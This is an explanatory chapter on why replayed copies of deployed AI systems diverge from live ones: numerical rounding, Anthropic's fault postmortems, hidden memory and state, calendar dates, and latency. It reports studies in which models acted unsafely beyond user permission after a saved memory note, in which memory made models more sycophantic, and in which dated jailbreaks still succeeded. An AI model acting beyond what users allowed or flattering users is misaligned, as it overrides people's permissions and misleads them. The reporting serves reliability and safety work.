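Chips with identical tensor cores can give different results. When Cooper and colleagues ran one fixed set of tensor-core kernels, the A100 and L40S gave the same bits in all nine tests, which fits the table, and both differed from the H100 every time. But when cuBLAS chose the kernels for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the A100 and L40S gave different results in all seven tests. That arithmetic follows IEEE 754 on both chips, so the differences came from the order of the additions.

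A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, can also change the arithmetic unnoticed. TF32 is a fast tensor-core format that keeps only 10 binary places of each input. Cooper and colleagues switched it off in PyTorch, the framework that ran their model, but kernels compiled with Triton, a language for writing GPU programs, still used it unless the programmer disabled it for each operation separately. The largest error was about 160 times as large as with true 32-bit arithmetic. An engineer relying on a log of the PyTorch setting would have wrongly concluded that those kernels were not using TF32.

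### Twelve ways to run the same test

The number format determines how much a change in the order of additions can alter the result. BF16, short for bfloat16, uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent and 7 for the binary digits after the leading 1. FP16 uses 5 and 10, so it is eight times finer but can't store anything above 65,504. FP32 uses 23 of its 32 bits for those digits.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.0043, which is just over halfway from 1 to 1.0078, so it rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each addition rounds back to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

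To measure the effect on whole answers, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 configurations. They used two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The number of GPUs matters because a model spread over several of them computes parts of its sums on different chips and then adds the parts together. All runs used greedy decoding. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering:

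| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | MATH500 problems with differing answers | Average first differing token, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 99.6% | 65 |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 86.0% | 395 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 5.8% | 1,826 |

The 9 per cent figure that other papers often repeat is the standard deviation of BF16 accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the typical deviation was a little under three problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the wording of almost every BF16 answer differed somewhere between configurations, but accuracy varied by only about a point.

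The experiment varied batch size as well as hardware, so the 9 points don't measure the effect of chips alone. Yuan and colleagues did find that token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, and suggested differences in floating-point hardware as one cause. Khattak and Mikaitis later found that the two chips' tensor cores do identical arithmetic on BF16 inputs, so the choice of kernels is a likelier explanation.

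On AIME'24, the same reasoning model's answer length in BF16 had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model. Some of the difference arises because the test let reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Still, a twin of a reasoning system could give a badly wrong estimate of an individual request's cost even when its answer is correct.

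Averaging over more randomly sampled answers made scores steadier. With 16 answers per AIME problem, the reasoning model's average score in BF16 varied between configurations with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Rounding can't explain why FP32 varied more, since it is the more precise format. Random draws alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points in averages over 1,920 answers (64 for each of 30 problems), so chance could account for all the remaining variation. A change of chip is therefore much less of a problem for a twin that forecasts rates from many samples than for one that must repeat a single answer.

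Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues' alternative, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged between configurations, and it used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32.

### Two 16-bit formats on one chip

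Changing the number format can change a model's answers even on the same chip. Developers usually publish one set of weights, and serving software converts it to BF16 or FP16 according to its defaults. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared the two formats on identical hardware, using six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. Repeated runs in either format were bit-identical, so a live system and a twin using different formats would each pass a separate repeatability test.

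Many of the flips come from exact ties. Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 20.03 and 20.05. Near 20, BF16 can store only multiples of 0.125, so both scores become 20 and the software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the token with the lower ID number. FP16's steps are about 0.016, so the second token still scores higher and is chosen. Du and colleagues studied 59 mathematics prompts on which TinyLlama, the smallest model, gave different outputs. In 30 of them, the top two scores were exactly tied in BF16 where the outputs first differed.

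Switching number formats can change individual answers while barely affecting overall accuracy. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27 per cent in BF16 and 28 per cent in FP16, but 19 answers changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. The model scored poorly because the prompt lacked the usual chat formatting. Llama-3.2-3B, tested with its normal formatting, scored 66 per cent, and only 2 per cent of its answers changed. On programming problems, only 26 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's outputs matched token for token across the two formats, but 98 per cent of the programs gave the same result when run.

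Du and colleagues also tested a partial fix. A model's last layer converts its internal state into a score for every token. Their software recomputes that layer in FP32 whenever the top two scores are less than 0.001 apart, which happened at about 1 per cent of steps. On an A10G GPU, this raised exact agreement for TinyLlama from 41 to 63 per cent on the mathematics problems and by 25 percentage points on each of two programming benchmarks, while adding less than 4 per cent to the running time. Of the 59 diverging mathematics prompts, 30 triggered the recomputation, and 22 of those matched afterwards. The other 29 diverged at steps with wider gaps, where differences had already built up in earlier layers.

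Agreement fell from 63 to 44 per cent when the software also recomputed the normalisation before the last layer. The extra precision changed scores at steps where the formats had already agreed, and some of those changes caused new flips. Converting all the arithmetic to FP32 raised agreement to 88 per cent. Du and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 points of disagreement to the stored weights, which had already been rounded differently in each format. In y = f(w, x, h, c, t, r), the format alters w as well as c.

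The fix helps little on a busy server, because its benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more. The fix also gained only 1 point when one copy ran every layer in an 8-bit format. The gain varied by model, from 36 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 3 for Qwen2.5-3B on the same GPU. No test used random sampling or applied the fix to a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

### One order of addition for every chip

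Extra precision makes flips rarer, but only an exact match rules them out. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million positions. About 1 per cent of the gaps were below 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 were below 0.001. In that range, the share of positions at risk is proportional to the size of the numerical noise, so making the arithmetic ten times more precise makes flips about ten times rarer.

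Cooper and colleagues therefore designed a set of kernels, called ReproFuse, that fix the order of every addition in a model's linear layers. These layers multiply by weight matrices and do most of the model's arithmetic. ReproFuse uses a basic instruction instead of tensor cores. The instruction multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once. The IEEE 754 standard specifies its result to the last bit, so every chip that follows the standard gives the same answer.

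The kernels also have to perform those instructions in the same order everywhere. Cooper and colleagues tuned the settings once and fixed them, so the settings depend only on the sizes of the matrices, not on the chip. When a kernel splits a long sum, the number of pieces depends only on the sum's length. The kernel adds the terms of each piece in order, and a second kernel adds the subtotals in order. Atomic adds, the usual alternative, gave 50 different results in 50 runs in most of the tests. During text generation, the settings also stay the same for every batch size from 1 to 64, which makes the kernels batch-invariant over that range.

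ReproFuse is 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. LayerCast writes a full FP32 copy of each weight matrix to the GPU's memory and reads it back. ReproFuse reads the BF16 weights and converts them inside the chip, so it moves half as much data, and moving weights takes much of the time when a model generates text. Ordinary tensor-core kernels are still faster. At typical sizes, switching the ReproFuse kernels to TF32 made them 2.4 times as fast for generating text and 5.6 times as fast for reading prompts.

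In tests on the A100, L40S and H100, ReproFuse's linear layers produced bit-identical results for every matrix size. Cooper and colleagues then ran three models on four benchmarks and counted the problems whose greedy output differed between any two of the chips. With ordinary BF16, outputs differed on 31 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, they differed on at most 0.51 per cent. With ReproFuse, they differed on only one problem across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

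They traced that difference to attention on the H100. ReproFuse doesn't cover attention, normalisation or the software that picks tokens, and these can still use different kernels on different chips. The gap between the top two scores was bit-identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4 per cent of positions. It was identical between those chips and the H100 at only 9.6 per cent, although the chosen tokens almost always agreed. The tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, each on a single Nvidia GPU. Nvidia now offers a setting that fixes the order of addition for plain sums on all its architectures, but a language model would need the same guarantee for every operation.

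### Anthropic's three faults

Running one model on several kinds of hardware can also expose it to outright faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The first fault sent ordinary requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, 0.8 per cent of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's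 programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same one. Suppose 16 per cent of requests go astray and every customer sends ten. If the router chose a server independently for each request, about 82 per cent of customers would get at least one bad answer, but almost nobody would get ten. If it always kept a customer on the same server, 16 per cent would get ten bad answers and the rest would get none. Anthropic's routing was closer to the second case, so some users complained of serious problems while others saw nothing wrong. The company deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own service and Google's cloud by 16 September. The rollout on Amazon's cloud was still in progress when the company published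 its account.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed an incorrect configuration to its TPU servers. A setting meant to improve speed occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the models wrote contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

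The third fault dates back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Claude usually samples only from the most probable tokens, so its software first has to find them. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the TPU works natively in FP32, and the compiler was allowed to convert some steps to FP32 for speed. As a result, two steps that should have picked the same token as the most probable sometimes picked different ones, and the software dropped the most probable token from the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround.

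On 26 August 2025, it deployed new code that corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a bug in a different operation, approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly and tolerates small errors among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after approximate top-k and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

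Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on that model on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after reading user reports consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and moved some related steps to FP32.

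A twin of the shop's assistant would have had trouble catching any of these faults. A twin that called the right server directly would have bypassed the faulty router, and one on GPUs would not have had the TPU configuration. Even a twin on TPUs could have missed the compiler bug if it ran one request at a time or if the engineers had turned on debugging to look for it.

### Why the tests missed them

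Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and deploys to a small group first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a wrong character in a program and corrects it a few lines later, a benchmark that scores only the finished program doesn't count the error.

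Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise could easily hide the routing fault. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of benchmark questions right on the correct servers but only 60 per cent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 per cent of questions go to the wrong servers, the score falls by 0.16 percentage points. If 16 per cent do, it falls by 3.2 points. The standard error of a score from 500 questions is about 1.8 points, so the smaller drop would be too small to detect and the larger one could easily be mistaken for chance.

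Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, particularly those that users haven't reported as feedback. The engineers therefore often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. The three faults also overlapped, which made diagnosis harder because each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change.

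Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the live service. This is especially important for the routing fault, because a test sent through the live router can be misrouted in the same way as a customer's request. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

### Telling rounding from a fault

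The share of answers that differ is a poor guide to whether something is wrong. When Du and colleagues changed Qwen2.5-3B's number format, 82 per cent of its outputs changed, but its accuracy changed by only one point. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected less than 1 per cent of requests, but the answers to those requests were worse.

The first token that differs is more informative, because rounding usually flips only near-ties. In Cooper and colleagues' BF16 tests, the median gap between the top two scores at that token was 0.125, which makes the second token about 88 per cent as probable as the first (exp(−0.125) ≈ 0.88). A Thai character in the middle of an English sentence would normally be far less probable than that. Engineers can look for such cases by scoring each token from the live system with a correctly working copy of the model. If the live system samples at random, it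 will sometimes produce unlikely tokens even when it is working correctly, so engineers have to check whether those tokens appear more often than their probabilities predict.

The effects of rounding also tend to cancel out over many answers, as with the nine that were right only in BF16 and the ten that were right only in FP16. Misrouting and corrupted tokens made answers worse on balance, so the damage is easier to see with more answers. But this test applies to averages, and a rounding difference can still turn one customer's refund into a refusal. An opposite change for another customer doesn't help the first.

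Rounding can cause a fault when a program depends on two calculations giving exactly the same result. In the bug that Anthropic found in December 2024, the difference between BF16 and FP32 was small, and in most of the model it would at worst have swapped two near-equal tokens. But when two steps in the sampling code identified different tokens as the most probable, the code discarded the one that actually was.

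## What does the live system remember that the twin does not?

Suppose the shop's engineers have matched the twin's chips, number formats and batch sizes to the live system's. They replay the customer's messages and the twin still grants the refund. The live assistant may have had hidden state, such as a saved note about the customer, an older copy of the returns policy or an extra line in its instructions. Unlike most rounding differences, hidden state can reverse a decision that wasn't close.

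A model's weights don't change while people use it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that anything an assistant seems to remember from a conversation must therefore be in the current prompt or stored outside the model, in logs, profiles, documents and search indexes. The product selects text from these stores to add to the prompt. Other hidden state never appears as text, but determines a request's settings, which model receives the request, or whether any model receives it.

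| Where the state lives | How it reaches the output | Would a log of user messages reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The software puts earlier messages, replies and tool results into the prompt | Only the user's half, and only if the log starts at the beginning |
| Memory from earlier sessions | The software adds saved notes or a profile to the prompt | No |
| Caches | A stored answer can replace a call to the model | No |
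| Retrieval indexes | A search adds passages from documents to the prompt | No |
| User settings | They change the request's parameters or add instructions | Only if the user typed the change into the chat |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions come before the user's messages | No |
| Feature flags and experiments | They select which version of the code handles the request | No |
| Routing | It selects the model or server that answers | No |
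| Calendar date | The software writes today's date into the prompt | Only if the log has timestamps and the reader knows that the software adds the date |

The files and services that an agent acts on are hidden state too, but they also change in response to what it does.

### Two missed escalations

Hidden state can make a twin behave differently from the live system even when no language model is involved. Suppose the shop's software counts the complaints in each session and passes the customer to a human from the third complaint onwards. A customer sends five complaints, and the engineers start the twin at the fourth with its counter at zero. The twin counts only two complaints, so unlike the live system, it doesn't pass the customer to a human.

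| Complaint | Live count | Live system | Twin's count | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Replies | – | Not running |
| 2 | 2 | Replies | – | Not running |
| 3 | 3 | Escalates | – | Not running |
| 4 | 4 | Escalates | 1 | Replies |
| 5 | 5 | Escalates | 2 | Replies |

The twin receives both remaining messages correctly and misses both escalations. If the customer had complained a sixth time, the twin's count would have reached three and it would have escalated too. An engineer who looked only at the end of long sessions would see no problem.

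A twin that receives every message in a fresh session never escalates, but it can look accurate. If only 30 of every 1,000 sessions reach a third complaint, the twin handles the other 970 correctly and scores 97 per cent.

In this example, the engineers could fix the twin by copying one number, the count of 3. If a language model instead decides when to escalate by reading the conversation, there is no counter to copy. The twin needs the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies and tool results, which a log of user messages doesn't include.

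### Notes from earlier conversations

Many assistants also carry information from one session to the next. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, along with the personal assistant OpenClaw. All four build a lasting record of a user from past conversations. If an assistant loads this record at the start of a session, the new conversation may contain no sign of it.

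*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a short note can change a model's behavior. Claude models did minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the model saved a note about this. In a fresh session, the same model then received a simulated task with much higher stakes, in which it should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

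Without the notes, the models acted unsafely in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes. With them, the rate was 66 to 81 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 35 to 58 per cent for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. A twin that lacked the notes would have predicted almost no unsafe actions. Liang and colleagues chose tasks that went beyond what the user had permitted, so the figures aren't estimates of how often the models act unsafely in ordinary use.

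The form of the memory matters too. When the researchers loaded the full transcript of the earlier session instead of the model's note, the two models' unsafe rates were 10 to 60 per cent. The shop's engineers therefore need the note that the live system loaded, and can't assume that an old transcript will replace it. They also can't reliably recreate the note by rerunning the old session. Across five models, between 69 and 94 per cent of the notes stated a standing rule for future sessions and the rest did not, so a rerun might produce a note of the other kind.

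Missing memory also does not affect every model in the same way. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without each person's history. With a memory profile distilled from that history, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of overly agreeable answers rose by 45 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's by 33 per cent, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the raw conversations but not with the profile.

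In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared real accounts with models that had no stored history. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and sent the same prompts to the same models through an API, which lets other programs call a model. Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of the API answers to a request for five companies, and in 35 per cent of the answers from users' accounts. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because a chat product can also have its own system prompt and settings.

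Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate real users by adding invented profiles to the API prompts. For the nine prompts that asked for recommendations, this tended to produce even more varied answers than the real accounts did. The answers of a twin with made-up memories can therefore vary more than the live system's, and its operators would have to check them against real ones.

### Stored answers and changing documents

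Some services save money by reusing old answers. *MemBoost* (2026) describes a semantic cache, which stores past questions with their answers and converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a new question is close enough to an old one, the cache returns the old answer without running the model.

Suppose one customer asks whether the shop accepts returns of unopened printers, and the assistant says yes. A second customer asks about opened printers. The two questions look alike, so the cache may return the same yes, although the policy says no. A twin with an empty cache would call the model and might well answer correctly. The second customer's log contains the question and the wrong answer, but not the earlier exchange that caused the mistake.

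Such errors are hard for the operator to notice. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) points out that the cache gets fresh answers to compare with only for the questions it passes to the model, not for those it answers itself. A twin that bypasses the cache could supply the missing comparison, as long as nobody mistakes its answers for what customers received.

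A retrieval index also affects the prompt. If the assistant searches the shop's documents before replying, its answer depends on which documents were in the index at that moment and how the search ranked them. If engineers replay Tuesday's conversation on Friday, after someone has revised the refund policy, the model receives the original question with the revised policy.

### Settings, flags and routing

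A system prompt is text that users don't normally see and that the operator can change between two messages. The software often attaches user settings, such as the preferred language or the amount of reasoning, to each request as parameters.

Feature flags are switches that let an operator turn part of a program on for some users and off for others. In an experiment, the operator uses them to give two groups different versions. Two customers can therefore send the same words to the same product on the same day and have them processed by different code. The engineers' own accounts are often in a group that no customer belongs to.

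Earlier messages can influence routing, which selects the server or model for a request. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's "sticky" routing kept sending some users back to the wrong servers. An agent may also hand parts of its work to another model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Reddit users reported that Claude Code passed tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, and that this was visible only in its detailed logs.

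### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive or generally worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API was unaffected, so engineers who sent a user's messages directly to it would have bypassed all three changes.

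The first change was to Claude Code's default effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At the high level, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, which in its tests made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Claude Code displayed a notice about the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. One user, replying to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team on Hacker News, reported learning of the change only after the quality had plunged, and lost about a day of work as a result. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

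The second change involved the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this in the conversation history, so the reasoning behind each edit is available to the model on later turns. Anthropic's servers also cache the processed conversation, but they clear that cache after a period of inactivity. Replying to the Hacker News user 6keZbCECT2uB, who often left sessions idle for hours or days, Cherny gave the extreme example of someone returning to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour. The server would have to process all of it again, which would use up a significant share of that person's usage limit. The team first tried advice and in-product tips, then tested removing old tool results, old messages or old reasoning. Removing the reasoning worked best.

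On 26 March, Anthropic released a version that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, and then resume sending the full reasoning history. Because of a bug, every later request in that session also made the server discard all but the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

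The repeated clearing also stopped the cached conversation from matching the new request. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported their usage limits running out faster than expected. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

Replaying a user's messages would probably not have exposed the bug. It was triggered when the user sent nothing for an hour, and a replay that sends the messages one after another has no such gap. Saving the conversation on the user's computer wouldn't have helped much either. Anthropic's *Context editing*, the documentation for the clearing feature, explains that the server removes the material before the prompt reaches Claude, while the user's program keeps the full history, so an engineer reading that history would see material that was missing from the model's prompt.

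Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback or reproduce the reported problems through internal use or evaluations. Two unrelated changes hid the reasoning bug. One was a staff-only experiment with message queues. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the versions that customers had. Code reviews and automated tests had also missed the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

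Some people routinely worked in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 such sessions open when he wrote about the incident in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recent ones. A test suite of only fresh sessions would have missed most of his use.

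The third change was a line in the system prompt. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, so it told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no decline in several weeks of internal tests and added the line on 16 April. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

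A twin would have to reproduce different changes depending on the date. On 1 April, a user with default settings who returned to an old session would have had both medium effort and the reasoning bug. On 8 April, only the bug remained. On 12 April, none of the three changes was active. On 18 April, the length limit was active. Engineers who built a twin from the current version in May and replayed complaints from all four days would have found no fault in any of the replays.

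Users had trouble investigating from outside. One user analysed 6,852 stored session files and, according to InfoQ, found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it first, and was reasoning less. Cherny replied that a display setting hid the reasoning from users and kept it out of the files on their computers, so its absence from a file didn't mean the model had stopped reasoning. The user still maintained that Anthropic had cut reasoning drastically, and the files alone could not show whether it had.

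Anthropic could answer some questions of this kind from its own records. In another exchange, bcherny used them to confirm that a user's sessions had requested high effort every time. The records also showed that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. In the mode those sessions used, the model determines how much to reason on each turn, so copying the effort setting would not have guaranteed the same amount of reasoning in a twin.

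Anthropic responded by promising that a larger share of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features. The staff version had in effect been a twin of the public one, and a flag that only staff had was enough to hide a serious fault. Using the public build removes that difference, but staff would also need to use it as customers do, including leaving sessions for an hour and coming back to them. Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to roll out changes more slowly if they might make the model less capable.

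### Today's date

Many models come with a chat template, a piece of code that arranges the messages into the exact text the model reads. Some templates, including the one for Llama-3.2, insert today's date. When Cooper and colleagues compared outputs from different GPUs, some of their test runs extended past midnight, so the same question reached different GPUs with different dates. This caused a difference of up to 37.6 per cent between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed.

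The result looked like a hardware effect, which is what the researchers were testing for. It appeared even when they used special kernels that fix the order of additions. The cause was a date field in the model's template, so they set the date to a fixed value in all the experiments they reported. The templates for their other two models had no date field, and those models didn't show the problem. An engineer who runs a live system on Monday and its twin on Tuesday could also mistake the effect of a changed date for a hardware effect.

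Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on four benchmarks whose answers don't depend on the date. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3 per cent of answers between right and wrong, about the same as the 4.2 per cent switched by changing the batch size from 32 to 8. Between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, the median was 6.6 per cent, but overall accuracy moved by only 2.3 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. With the date and the rest of the set-up fixed, reruns matched byte for byte.

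None of the eleven widely used evaluation programs they examined fixed the date by default, and few saved the complete prompt.

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice tests and 7.8 points on school mathematics problems, with a maximum of 14.4. These gaps compare the extremes of the year, so two ordinary days would usually differ by much less. No date was consistently good or bad across models. For one model on one benchmark, changing the date caused slightly more variation in accuracy than changing the batch size, number format or type of GPU, and as much as rewording the system prompt.

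A twin's operator may not control the date the model receives. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called GPT-5.1 with an empty system prompt, OpenAI's servers still added the current date. Over one week, the model's accuracy varied by up to 4 per cent on one benchmark, although two runs on the same day always gave the same score. A complete record of what the shop's software sent would not contain the date that the provider added.

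The date can also change an answer for a good reason. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, a customer who bought a kettle on 1 March and writes on 28 March is entitled to a refund. A twin that replays the message on 5 April with that day's date in its prompt may refuse the refund. *ViAdminShift* (2026) measured a similar effect with questions about Vietnamese wards that a 2025 reform had merged into others. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the outdated answer alone 6 per cent of the time with a plain system prompt, and at least 80 per cent of the time when the prompt set the date to 1 January 2025, before the reform.

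A wrong date can also make a safety problem seem to have disappeared. Zahran and colleagues reran 786 jailbreaks, prompts that had got a small Llama model to give harmful answers. With the original date, all 786 responses matched the originals exactly. With each of eight other dates, 68 to 85 per cent of the jailbreaks still worked. More than half failed on at least one date, but only 2.5 per cent failed on all eight. An engineer who replays a reported jailbreak once, on a later day, and gets a harmless answer therefore has little reason to think the weakness is gone.

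## How does timing change behaviour?

Timing can change what a system does even when every recorded input stays the same. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), and its planner, the software that chooses how to steer and brake, takes 100 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a command. The car travels 2 metres between the moment the camera takes the image and the moment the command takes effect. If the twin's planner takes 300 milliseconds to process the same image, the car travels 6 metres before the same command takes effect, which may be too late for a turn.

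### The world moves while the model computes

Bench2Drive, a driving test in the CARLA simulator, normally pauses the simulated world until the planner answers, which leaves out the planner's delay. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one planner with and without this pause, running it on 220 routes three times at each delay without changing its weights. Without the pause, the simulated car kept moving with its old steering, throttle and brake settings until a new command arrived.

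| Added delay | Distance covered at 20 m/s | Driving score | Successful runs out of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms (standard test) | 0 m | 80.30 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 2 m | 75.62 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 10 m | 50.24 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 20 m | 11.32 | 6 |

The planner took about 110 milliseconds on the team's own hardware, so 75.62 is a better guide to its driving than the standard score of 80.30. At a delay of one second, the planner was also deciding only once a second, because it began each new decision only when the previous command took effect, so delay doesn't explain the whole collapse. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a set-up that can separate the effect of delay from the effect of less frequent decisions. In one setting, the controller still decides every 50 milliseconds but each command takes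 effect 50 milliseconds late, while in others the delay and the interval between decisions grow together.

Researchers have counted computing time against a system's score since at least 2020, when Li, Wang and Ramanan published *Towards Streaming Perception*, a computer vision paper. Delays have grown as people have started to control machines with much larger models. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed. The car carried on with its current command while the model worked out the next one. The median time to issue a driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. Even with Astra, the car typically moved about 4 metres between the camera taking a picture and the model issuing a command. Astra was the only model to finish the course,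 on its second attempt, but each model had only one trial, so the ranking could easily change.

In an earlier version of the test software, the model drew a path and the software checked it before the car followed it. In one run, the car rolled 2.4 metres while the model was planning. The software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path. In a twin with a faster connection to the same model, the software might have accepted the same path.

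A robot arm can stop and wait for its next actions, but waiting changes how it moves. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) uses π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images into movements. The model produces a chunk of 50 actions at a time, one for every 20 milliseconds. The usual method carries out 25 of them, then pauses the arm until the next chunk is ready. These pauses produce motion that wasn't in the model's training data.

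The alternative is to compute the next chunk while the arm is moving. If that takes 120 milliseconds, the arm carries out six more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready. If the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it under, switching halfway would jerk the arm. Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, keeps the actions that the arm will carry out during the computation unchanged and generates the rest of the new chunk to continue from them. It also uses the remaining old actions as a guide, giving less weight to later ones.

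Researchers tested the methods in 480 trials of six real tasks, such as striking a match to light a candle, and added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay in some trials. As the delay grew, the robot got steadily less done when it paused between chunks, but just as much done with real-time chunking. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arm shake badly enough to trigger its protective stop at both added delays. Real-time chunking also completed tasks faster than pausing did, even with the pauses subtracted. The researchers attributed this to fewer mistakes and less retrying.

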